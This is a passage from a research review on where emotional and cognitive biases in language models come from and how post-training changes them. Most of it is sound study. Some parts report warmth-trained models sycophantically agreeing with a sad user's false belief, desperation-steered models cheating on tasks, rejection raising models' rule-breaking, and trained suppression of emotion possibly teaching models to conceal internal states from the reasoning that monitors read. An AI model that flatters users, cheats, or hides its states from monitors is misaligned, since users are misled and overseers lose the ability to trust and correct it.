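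Their second point is good evidence that biases can have other origins. The first is weaker, because a model can exaggerate a pattern that it learned accurately. If 60% of the people in its training text choose the safe option, a model that always gives the most likely answer will choose the safe option every time.

None of the 32 tests induced an emotion, and both base models are small and old by current standards. The swapping experiment is therefore mainly a reason to test base models carefully before attributing biases related to fear or anger to post-training.

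### Human-like curves from arithmetic alone

A model can develop something resembling loss aversion even without training on sentences. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a model of about 10 million parameters, on a million computer-generated equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. To make the numbers realistic, they matched amounts of money to the frequencies of debits from UK bank accounts, and probabilities to the frequencies of English phrases for describing chances.

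They then looked at how the trained model represented amounts from −300 to 300. Reduced to a single dimension, these representations formed a curve that flattened as amounts grew and was steeper for losses than for gains, with a best-fitting lambda of 1.4. A regression that used the model's representations of gambles explained 70.8% of the variation in human choices across a large set of risky problems, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory, the standard account of risky choice that includes lambda.

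Zhu and colleagues used human data to fit the link between Arithmetic-GPT's representations and people's decisions. The model never made a choice itself, so this isn't evidence that it was loss averse. The number frequencies also carried some information about human life. When the researchers drew numbers evenly from the whole range instead, the regression did almost as well (69.3%), but the curves looked less like people's.

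The result gives an explanation of loss aversion that doesn't involve emotion. A lambda above 1 could partly reflect how often different amounts appear in the training data, which would make it weak evidence that a model had absorbed people's fear of losing. That explanation can't account for why a story about a house fire would change a choice between gambles, because the story leaves the amounts and odds unchanged.

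### Copying biases from reports about people

Textbooks and papers could introduce a bias more directly, because they state how people behave. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy behavior reported in a prompt, running 100 separate sessions per condition for each model.

The studies used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one. In the first study, the prompt included a report that people preferred one currency, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the sessions followed the human preference. When it was 5, half the lottery's value, 17.0% still did.

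Following the crowd could be sensible here, since people might have an unstated reason to prefer Tenits. The second study therefore reported choices that reveal no preference, such as 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, which anyone who considers the currencies equal would make. The models still favored the currency people had chosen, with an effect size (d) of 0.72. The paper gives the first study's effect as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another, so the effects in the two studies were probably similar. GPT-4o inferred in every session that people preferred the chosen currency, but the prompt also stated that people tend to treat the currencies differently, which encouraged that inference.

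The third study described an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin flips. Some prompts described loss-averse participants, and others described participants who favored gains. The experiment had either 10,583 participants or 43. With 43 people, a reported rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the larger sample. The size made almost no difference to the models:

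| Model | Lambda after loss-averse results, large / small sample | Lambda after gain-seeking results, large / small sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 / 1.22 | 1.07 / 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 / 1.74 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

The last study put real research in the prompt. With no paper, GPT-4o had a lambda of 1.09. Its lambda rose to 1.79 with the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports an average human lambda of 1.96, and to 1.52 with the full paper. With the abstract by Yechiam and Zeif, which reports almost no loss aversion, GPT-4o's lambda was 1.04. Qwen's lambda changed much less, reaching only 1.17 with the abstract by Brown and colleagues.

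Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The last study only weakly supports this, because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided in their answers. A model that read about loss-averse people and then acted loss averse may have been following that instruction, much as a model does when told to act afraid.

All four studies also put the reports in the prompt. A paper in the training data, among trillions of other words, could have a much weaker effect. GPT-4o's results suggest that it does. Its training text almost certainly included many descriptions of strong loss aversion, yet its lambda was close to 1 when there was no paper in the prompt. Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested also had lambdas near 1.

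Published descriptions of these biases may influence a model more when the prompt evokes them. An instruction to act afraid could do so, which would help explain why models given that instruction refuse gambles more consistently than frightened people do.

### What forms during pretraining

Researchers can also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them to find out when a tendency appears. No published study seems to have done this for the effect of fear or anger on decisions, but several have used checkpoints to trace related tendencies.

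*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied social stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the stereotyping appeared within the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterward. The model's bias toward stereotyped wordings was also stronger when the words in them occurred together more often in its training text. This is some of the best evidence that a bias can come from ordinary word statistics, though linking a group with an adjective is much simpler than choosing between gambles.

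Directions for personality traits appear even earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced them.

Emotion representations are also present before post-training. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied Anthropic's method to the base model Gemma 2 27B. The main axis of the model's emotion vectors correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The correlation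 was 0.71 to 0.72 in the base models and 0.76 to 0.78 in the tuned ones, a difference below the threshold Hollowell had set in advance for a meaningful change. Tuning may still make emotions easier to detect. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), classifiers identified emotions more accurately from the internal activity of fine-tuned models than from that of pretrained models.

Much of this structure may be shallow. Hollowell found that the fixed list of numbers each model assigns to a word, before processing any context, has a correlation of about 0.5 with the word's pleasantness. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a test that averaged such word vectors over a whole story, ignoring word order. The averages identified the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, against about 8% by chance, even though the instructions for writing the stories banned naming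 the emotion. A base model could therefore represent emotions well just by learning which words appear together, but that alone wouldn't make it choose differently after a frightening story.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested the link between emotion and choice at four stages of training in OLMo-2-32B. The model processed descriptions of visits to two places with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2." The researchers steered the model toward pleasant or unpleasant emotion during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

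The finished assistant tended to choose a zone it had processed under pleasant steering and avoid one it had processed under unpleasant steering, even when the visible text was identical. This effect was nearly absent in the base model. It grew a little after instruction tuning and reached almost its final size after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. But the direction for pleasantness barely changed after pretraining.

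On this evidence, pretraining supplies a representation of emotion and post-training connects it to the assistant's choices. If so, calling an emotional bias "inherited from pretraining" is only half right. This account would also fit the difference between a model predicting how a frightened person would choose and choosing that way itself.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the base model may just have handled the final question badly, as OLMo-7B and T5 seem to have done with multiple-choice tests. In some runs the descriptions were more pleasant for one zone, and even this difference, visible in the text, had little effect on the base model's choice. Most stories would send a visitor back to the nicer place, so a good text predictor should have favored it. Berg and Kaiser could check this explanation by ending the text as a story, with a character about to return to one of the zones,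 and measuring which label the base model predicts.

As in Anthropic's experiment on preferences between activities, the steering was tied to one of the options, so it differs from an incidental emotion.

### Changing the training text

Checkpoints can show when a tendency appears, but researchers have to change the training text to find out what caused it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did this for the behavior of AI systems by comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed only in what it contained about AI. Two versions of the text included added computer-written articles, papers and stories, with AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. These additions made up about 1% of the text.

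Each model then answered questions as an AI assistant, choosing between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
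| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of behavior in training text can therefore change what a model chooses, including in situations that the descriptions don't cover. The effect of the good examples lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. However, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the unchanged one after post-training, so an effect in a base model can evidently reverse later.

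This makes it more plausible that stories about frightened people could shape a model's decisions. But the added documents described AI systems, and the questions addressed the model as an AI system, so the analogy is imperfect. To pick up an emotional bias this way, the model would have to carry a habit over from human characters to an AI assistant.

The effects of changing a corpus can also be hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 mixtures of text. Removing Reddit brought gender stereotyping closer to neutral on two tests, but moved racial stereotyping in opposite directions on the same two tests. Removing an emotional source such as a forum would be a crude way to study emotional bias, because it would also change the vocabulary, topics and style of the text.

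### The experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would leave the emotions and decisions in the text and change only the relationship between them. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on four versions of a corpus, give them all the same post-training, and test them with irrelevant frightening and neutral passages before a choice between gambles. The three possible sources predict different results for the finished assistants:

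| Training text | Bias comes from people's decisions in text | Bias comes from descriptions of biases | Bias comes from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Fear reduces risk-taking | Fear reduces risk-taking | Fear reduces risk-taking |
| Frightened and calm people choose alike | Little or no effect | No change | No change |
| Frightened people take more risks than calm ones | Fear increases risk-taking | No change | No change |
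| No textbooks or papers about emotion and decisions | No change | Little or no effect | No change |

The version in which frightened people take more risks is the most informative. A bias might shrink for many reasons, including damage to the text from heavy editing, but a reversal would be hard to explain unless the model had learned from the decisions themselves. In the invented example of the broker's calls, frightened characters in this version would sell 40% of the time and calm ones 70%. If the sources work together, the results could fall between the values in the columns.

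Researchers should test the base models too, using stories as well as direct questions, since base models often do badly on direct questions. They would also need several random seeds for each corpus, because the scores in the swapping experiment varied a lot between seeds.

The main difficulty would be finding and rewriting enough passages in which an emotion precedes a decision. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs used about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, chips widely used to train AI. They also got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them only in the last 10% of base-model training. A first version of the experiment could start from an existing base model and change only the text in that final stage. If fear still reduced risk-taking, however, the model might already have learned the habit from the original corpus, and only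 a full training run could rule that out.

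## Does alignment training remove, mask or amplify these biases?

Post-training weakens some human-like biases and strengthens others, and its effect can depend on the developer. Instruction tuning strengthened two classic biases in early models, and training for warmth made assistants less accurate, especially with sad users. Google's post-training made a Gemma model express more distress under pressure than its base model did, while post-training made Qwen and OLMo models express less. Nobody seems to have published the most relevant comparison, which would show a base model and the assistant trained from it the same frightening passage and then offer both the same gamble.

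### What each answer predicts

Removal, masking and amplification predict different results when researchers compare a base model with the assistant built from it.

| Answer | Familiar tests | Unfamiliar settings | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No bias | No bias | The tendency is gone |
| Masking | No bias | The bias returns | The tendency remains |
| Amplification | More bias than in the base model | Usually more bias | The tendency is stronger, or has more influence on choices |

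Comparing biases in base and post-trained models is hard because base models often fail to answer the question. Suppose that fear makes a base model 30 percentage points more likely to choose a safe option when it answers the question, but it answers only one time in five and otherwise picks at random. Its measured bias would be 6 points. If post-training taught it to answer every time and changed nothing else, the measured bias would rise to 30 points. This would look like a fivefold amplification even though training had only revealed an existing tendency.

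Researchers can reduce this problem by showing the base model a few examples of the question format, or by writing the start of a reply and letting both versions continue it.

### Trick questions that stopped working

The best-known evidence that alignment training removes these biases comes from Hagendorff and colleagues, who found in 2023 that ChatGPT rarely fell for trick questions that had fooled earlier OpenAI models. In one classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided the tempting answer even when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning.

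This is weak evidence that post-training removes biases in general. ChatGPT differed from the older models in more than its post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The questions also had right answers, which developers can reward, whereas a choice between a sure $40 and a gamble has none.

Newer tests of finished models have found plenty of bias. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which models' clinical recommendations were biased, often more so than those of practicing doctors. Reasoning models still change their advice when a prompt gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success.

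Post-training makes some models worse at predicting human behavior, which could mean that it removes human biases or that it amplifies them. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a dataset covering about 208,000 participants in hundreds of experiments. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, base models predicted the participants' behavior better than their post-trained versions did. If 70% of people choose a safe option, a model could predict them badly by choosing it 50% of the time, which understates the human tendency, or 95% of the time, which exaggerates it.

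### Three biases before and after tuning

The main early evidence for amplification is an experiment by some of the researchers who later swapped instruction data between models. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with tuned versions on three biases:

- **Decoy effect:** Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others draws people toward the one it makes look good. For example, a phone may sell better next to one that costs more and has a lower quality rating.
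- **Certainty effect:** People give extra weight to a sure thing. They may prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but then prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both.
- **Belief bias:** People accept a bad argument more readily when its conclusion sounds true.

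As in the later swapping experiment, the questions came with and without a trigger, and positive scores mean a shift in the human direction. The score here is the share of questions on which the model chose the target answer with the trigger, minus the share without it. A model that chose the target 90% of the time with the trigger and 70% without it would score 0.20.

The table shows the scores before and after tuning. GPT-3 has three rows because Itzhak and colleagues also tested a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer.

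| Model | Decoy, cheaper target | Decoy, expensive target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, RLHF | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, tuned | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
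| Mistral 7B, base | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The certainty effect and belief bias rose in all three families, though T5's change in the certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were inconsistent. The tuned T5 moved toward the human pattern when the target was cheap and away from it when the target was expensive, partly because it already chose the expensive option nearly every time without a decoy.

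Some of this apparent amplification probably comes from base models answering badly. In the decoy task, base GPT-3 almost always chose the last option. The researchers also measured choices differently, using the written answers of tuned models but comparing the adjusted probabilities of the possible answers for base models.

The researchers showed Mistral's base model a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, to teach it the format. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. The base model evidently had the tendency already. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so the same may not be true of GPT-3 or T5.

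A similar explanation could apply to belief bias. GPT-3 models that were better at judging arguments were also more swayed by believable conclusions. A model that guesses can't show this bias, because a model has to process an argument to some extent before the conclusion can mislead it.

Later tuning did not move every bias in the same direction either. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 had a lower certainty score than the RLHF version of GPT-3 (0.20 compared with 0.43) but a higher decoy score for expensive targets (0.38 compared with zero).

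### Saying no and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) provide a better-controlled comparison in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In their experiments on moral dilemmas, models favored inaction more than people did. They call this omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting.

According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose to help others about half the time, whether helping meant acting or leaving things as they were. The models also helped about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required none.

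The models also tended to answer "no." The researchers asked people and four models about everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, wording each question in two opposite ways so that a consistent adviser would say yes to one and no to the other. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the wordings, while the models' differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

To find the source of omission and yes–no biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. PsyPost reports that only the chatbot showed these biases strongly.

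This comparison is more informative than the one in *Instructed to Bias* because Centaur was trained to answer experimental questions, so random answers are unlikely to have hidden any biases. Centaur showed neither bias, so fine-tuning alone doesn't produce them. The likely cause is the content of the chatbot training, perhaps because raters and developers prefer replies that discourage drastic action. The evidence comes from only one model family, and *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, another version of the paper, says only that the biases "likely arise" from chatbot fine-tuning.

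*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a bias toward answering "no" in models that are now old. Replacing neutral A and B answers with yes and no increased the number of English answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

A model can also seem free of this bias when it isn't. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, pointed out that a yes/no question combines the word "yes," its position among the printed options, and the verdict it expresses. He separated them by asking the same questions with neutral labels such as A and B, and by varying the label, the order, and whether the question asked about approving or opposing.

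He ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total pull of −0.91 toward "no," nearly all of it from the word (−0.70) and the position (−0.21). GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a total pull of only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions. But with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, so it would lean toward approving an action or opposing the same action, depending on which the question proposed. In a yes/no question, an aversion to the word "yes" could cancel this out.

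Luna's result resembles masking because a familiar test misses a large bias. But Huang did not test base models, so the result isn't evidence that training hid the bias. Asking a model to reason changed which kinds of pull it had but did not generally remove them, although Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small pulls.

Omission bias and a preference for "no" show how post-training could produce behavior that looks like human fear, though neither is an emotional bias by definition. An assistant that says no and recommends doing nothing can seem timid even if it learned both habits from its raters.

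### Alignment and risk aversion

Training a model to be harmless might also make it cautious about money. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful or honest replies, or on all three together. The full set had only about 180 examples, a quarter of which they held back for validation. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good reply declines to help.

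The researchers repeatedly asked each model whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor. The original model usually answered that it was risk-neutral. The model trained on all three principles called itself risk-averse 98% of the time.

In a second task, the models had $10 and could invest any part of it in an asset that was equally likely to double the money or lose it all. The fully trained model invested the least. This caution costs nothing on average, because a $5 investment returns either $10 or nothing, which averages to $5. But the model also shifted toward safer choices between an S&P 500 fund and Treasury notes, and telling it to love risk did not easily reverse the shift.

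In the last, more practical task, the models read companies' earnings calls and scored how much each company's investment was likely to change. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 after training on harmlessness and 0.001 after training on all three principles. Training on any one principle made the scores better at predicting actual investment, but after training on all three, the scores alone did not predict it significantly. The fully trained model may have become cautious or learned to give nearly the same answer to everything, which is a known risk of training on so few examples.

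The "base" model in this experiment, OpenPipe's mistral-ft-optimized-1227, was also not a true base model, since its name suggests earlier fine-tuning. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a small amount of additional alignment training, much less than a commercial assistant receives. Most of the recent assistants that Marks and Vollberg tested were only mildly cautious.

Other work confirms that fine-tuning can make a model more or less averse to risk, as the developer chooses. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found some risk aversion in all twelve models they tested, and showed that fine-tuning can set it to a chosen level. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that two training methods could do this, but prompting was ineffective.

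In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, standard utility theory described the choices of instruction-tuned models better than those of base models or models trained with human feedback. This suggests that instruction tuning made choices more consistent and that later training undid some of the gain, although other differences between the models may also have contributed.

A steady dislike of risk is a preference, so none of these results shows an emotional bias growing or shrinking. But they can mislead researchers, because a model that already refuses nearly every gamble can't refuse many more after reading something frightening. If alignment training lowers the rate of gambling from 50% to 5%, the largest drop that fear could cause shrinks from 50 percentage points to 5. The bias would seem to have nearly vanished even if the model was just as sensitive to fear as before.

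### Warm models and sad users

The experiment closest to a test of emotional bias concerns warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five assistants, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on real conversations in which the assistant's replies had been rewritten to sound warmer. The rewrites were meant to keep the same content.

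The researchers then tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for trivia, at 4.9. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.

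Some versions of the questions also included a statement about how the user felt. In one example, a user says he has been feeling down lately and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
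| User expresses deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| User states a false belief | 11 points |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 points |

A user's sadness has no bearing on the shape of the Earth, so it should not change the answer. The extra effect that warmth training gave to sadness is

(warm errors − original errors, with sadness) − (warm errors − original errors, without it) = 11.9 − 7.4 = 4.5 points.

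Sadness widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original models, whereas anger and happiness did not significantly change it. This is amplification of an emotional bias, unless sadness made the original models more accurate.

Several controls support the result. The warm models did about as well as before on general knowledge and math tests, except that Llama 3.1 8B got worse at general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after controlling for length. Most importantly, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the loss of accuracy.

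Ibrahim and colleagues expected this result because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language and reluctance to contradict someone should appear together in the training text. If that is right, the models learned the association in pretraining and warmth training brought it out. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), provides some support. Simply telling two of the original assistants to be warm also made them less accurate, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

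The harm from warmth training may depend on the training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They rewrote the training conversations so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies, which could teach a model to be kind without giving in. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the two studies' results conflict on how far the damage extends.

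All these comparisons start from finished assistants. They show that one kind of post-training can amplify an emotional bias, but not whether the original assistants were more or less sensitive to sadness than their base models.

### Distress in Gemma and other open models

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) provide the best comparison of base models and assistants under emotional pressure in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave models a task, such as an unsolvable number puzzle, and rejected every answer. Another model rated each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (complete breakdown), and a second rater's scores mostly matched.

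Gemma 3 27B's average negative emotion score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations included strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more), compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's worst replies turned into capital letters and strings of sad faces.

To find out where the distress came from, the researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo. Base models aren't built for conversation, so they had every model continue the openings of 20 distressed replies from Gemma. For replies to number puzzles, they used two cutoff points: soon after the start, before any emotion appeared, and at the first emotional words. They also paraphrased the openings so that Gemma's style would not give it an advantage.

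The base models behaved similarly. On number puzzles, none had an average score above 1.5. On other questions, whose openings already contained some emotion, strong distress appeared in 14% of continuations by OLMo's base model, 8% by Gemma's and 5% by Qwen's. Post-training widened the differences between the model families. From a neutral opening, strong distress appeared in 2% of continuations by Gemma's base model and 6% by its assistant, but in none by the Qwen and OLMo assistants.

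This method avoids much of the trouble with questioning base models, because they are trained to continue text. Its main weakness is that all 20 openings came from conversations in which Gemma had become distressed, so they could still favor Gemma's assistant even though they were paraphrased. Google has not published the details of Gemma's post-training, so Soligo and colleagues could not identify which part of it was responsible.

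Some evidence suggests that distressed language and distorted decisions occur together, though they are not the same thing. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), repeated rejection raised both a model's frustration scores and its rule-breaking. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma could issue a command to delete itself, and attributes the self-deletions to rejection because none occurred without it.

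### Did brief training calm Gemma or only quiet it?

Soligo and colleagues also tried to reduce the frustration in Gemma's replies. They had Gemma solve puzzles with reassuring messages added to the prompts, such as a reminder not to take tricky puzzles personally. They kept the calmest replies, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired each reply with a frustrated one to the same puzzle. They then used direct preference optimization to make the calm replies more likely.

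Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies reduced the share of replies with strong distress from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to factual and opinion questions, hostile users and longer conversations. Scores on tests of math, science and emotional understanding did not fall. Training on 650 calm replies alone did not work.

That might still be masking, so the researchers looked inside the model in two ways.

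1. **Which layers training had to change.** Suppressing emotional words should require changes only near the model's output. But training only the last 20 layers barely helped, while training a small group of middle layers, 30 to 35, worked nearly as well as training all of them.
2. **Which emotion words the hidden states favored.** The researchers took about 1,200 words for emotions and measured how strongly the hidden state at each layer pointed toward them, compared with ordinary conversations. In 12 frustrated conversations, negative emotions reached about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model but only about 0.5 in the retrained one, even though both processed the same text.

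Both results favor removal over masking. The second is less decisive because it comes from a method that detects emotion through words. The training made emotional words less likely, so the hidden states might point toward them less even if some other trace of the emotion remained. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because researchers can check their measurements only against the text.

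Retraining made Gemma much less likely to start expressing extreme distress, but it did not teach Gemma to stop once it had started. The researchers took extremely distressed replies, cut them off 200 tokens (words or parts of words) before the end, and had each model continue them. The retrained model still showed strong distress in 38% of its continuations, about as often as the base model. A test that always began with a calm conversation would miss this problem.

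The "calm" examples also may not have been entirely calm. In one reply that scored 0 for frustration, Gemma says it feels terrible for sending the user on a wild goose chase. The training may have taught the model to apologize politely and continue with the puzzle, which would be useful but not the same as having no reaction to failure.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports a related success with different training. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 of its own correct math solutions, narrated calmly, and 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a planted error. This reduced the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points. Including examples of recovery from mistakes may help more than training on calm answers alone, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

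### What is known about masking

Anthropic found that post-training also changed the emotional activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, making the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the vectors for high-intensity emotions less active. The training seems to have replaced one emotional profile with another. Only teaching the model to avoid emotional language should have left the vectors for intense emotions as active as before, and removing emotion in general should not have made the "gloomy" vector more active.

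Anthropic did not show how this shift affected decisions. A gloomier model might expect worse outcomes and take fewer risks, as fearful people do. It might also make fewer reckless mistakes, since adding negative emotions to Mythos Preview reduced its destructive actions.

Anthropic also warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them, a habit that could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. Soligo and colleagues raise a similar concern about more capable models, especially if developers train emotion out of the written reasoning they use to monitor those models.

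Some parts of this argument have evidence behind them, and others don't:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model can act on an emotion vector without emotional language | Shown by steering in Sonnet 4.5, where added desperation sometimes led to composed cheating |
| Post-training can change emotional language while leaving the internal state alone | Not shown; in Gemma, both appeared to fall |
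| Suppressing emotional language teaches a model to conceal | Conjecture |
| That habit spreads to other kinds of deception | Conjecture |

The steering result doesn't show that training can cause a mismatch between calm text and internal desperation, because the researchers added the desperation themselves.

Researchers could test whether training masks these biases by training one copy of a model to avoid emotional words and another to handle failure well, then giving both impossible programming tasks. If the first copy's bias is only masked, it should write calmly while its "desperate" vector stays high and it continues to cheat. To test whether concealment spreads, the researchers would also have to check whether that copy became less honest about unrelated things, such as whether it had completed a task.

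### Why no single answer covers every bias

Post-training combines several kinds of training with different goals. Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to avoid tempting mistakes in arithmetic, and rewarding kindness can teach it to agree with someone who is sad. Raters who dislike drastic advice may reward a preference for doing nothing. None of these goals refers to emotional bias, so any effect on it is a side effect, which can strengthen the bias in one developer's model and weaken it in another's.

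The biases also have different origins. Mistral's certainty effect seems to have been present in the base model, so tuning mostly made it visible. Llama's lean toward "no" appeared only after chatbot training. Berg and Kaiser's experiment on OLMo suggests a mixture of the two, because the base model already represented pleasantness but that representation influenced choices mainly after post-training.

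| Bias or tendency | Training stage compared | Direction of change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answers | GPT-3 models and ChatGPT | Mostly disappeared | Weak on the cause, since the models differed in other ways |
| Certainty effect | Base and tuned, three families | Increased | Moderate, but tuning may only have revealed it in Mistral |
| Belief bias | Base and tuned, three families | Increased | Moderate, with the same problem |
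| Decoy effect | Base and tuned, three families | Mixed | Weak |
| Omission bias and answering "no" | Base, chatbot and Centaur versions of Llama 3.1 | Appeared in the chatbot | Moderate, from one family |
| Risk aversion | Mistral before and after extra alignment training | Increased sharply | Weak beyond this model, and a preference rather than a bias |
| Errors with sad users | Five assistants before and after warmth training | Increased | Strong for warmth training, with no base models |
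| Distress under rejection | Base and post-trained, three families | Up in Gemma, down in Qwen and OLMo | Moderate |
| Distress under rejection | Gemma before and after 280 training pairs | Down in text and internal activity | Fairly strong, but the model still struggled to recover from distress |
| Emotion vectors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training | "Gloomy" and "reflective" up, intense emotions down | Measured directly, but in one model and without a link to decisions |
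| Effect of unrelated fear on gambles | No published comparison | Unknown | None |

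## When is an inherited bias misgeneralization, and how can it be found and reduced?

No published experiment seems to have shown that an emotional bias is misgeneralization, meaning that a capable model has learned a rule its developers didn't intend. The argument that this happens has four steps:

1. Most of the tasks on which developers train and test assistants contain no strong, irrelevant emotion.
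2. The rules "choose what serves the user" and "choose what a person in this emotional state would choose" therefore earn almost the same reward.
3. Pretraining has already taught the model how emotions change people's decisions, which makes the human-like rule an easy one to adopt.
4. Some real conversations do contain such an emotion, and the two rules then give different answers.

### Which steps have evidence

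The evidence that training data is mostly calm is indirect. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, ran an emotion classifier over 10 million documents from a large web corpus and found that most were neutral or happy, with a long tail of more emotional text. A model could still learn from that tail how frightened people make decisions. These results also describe only pretraining data. Post-training data matters more here, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for it.

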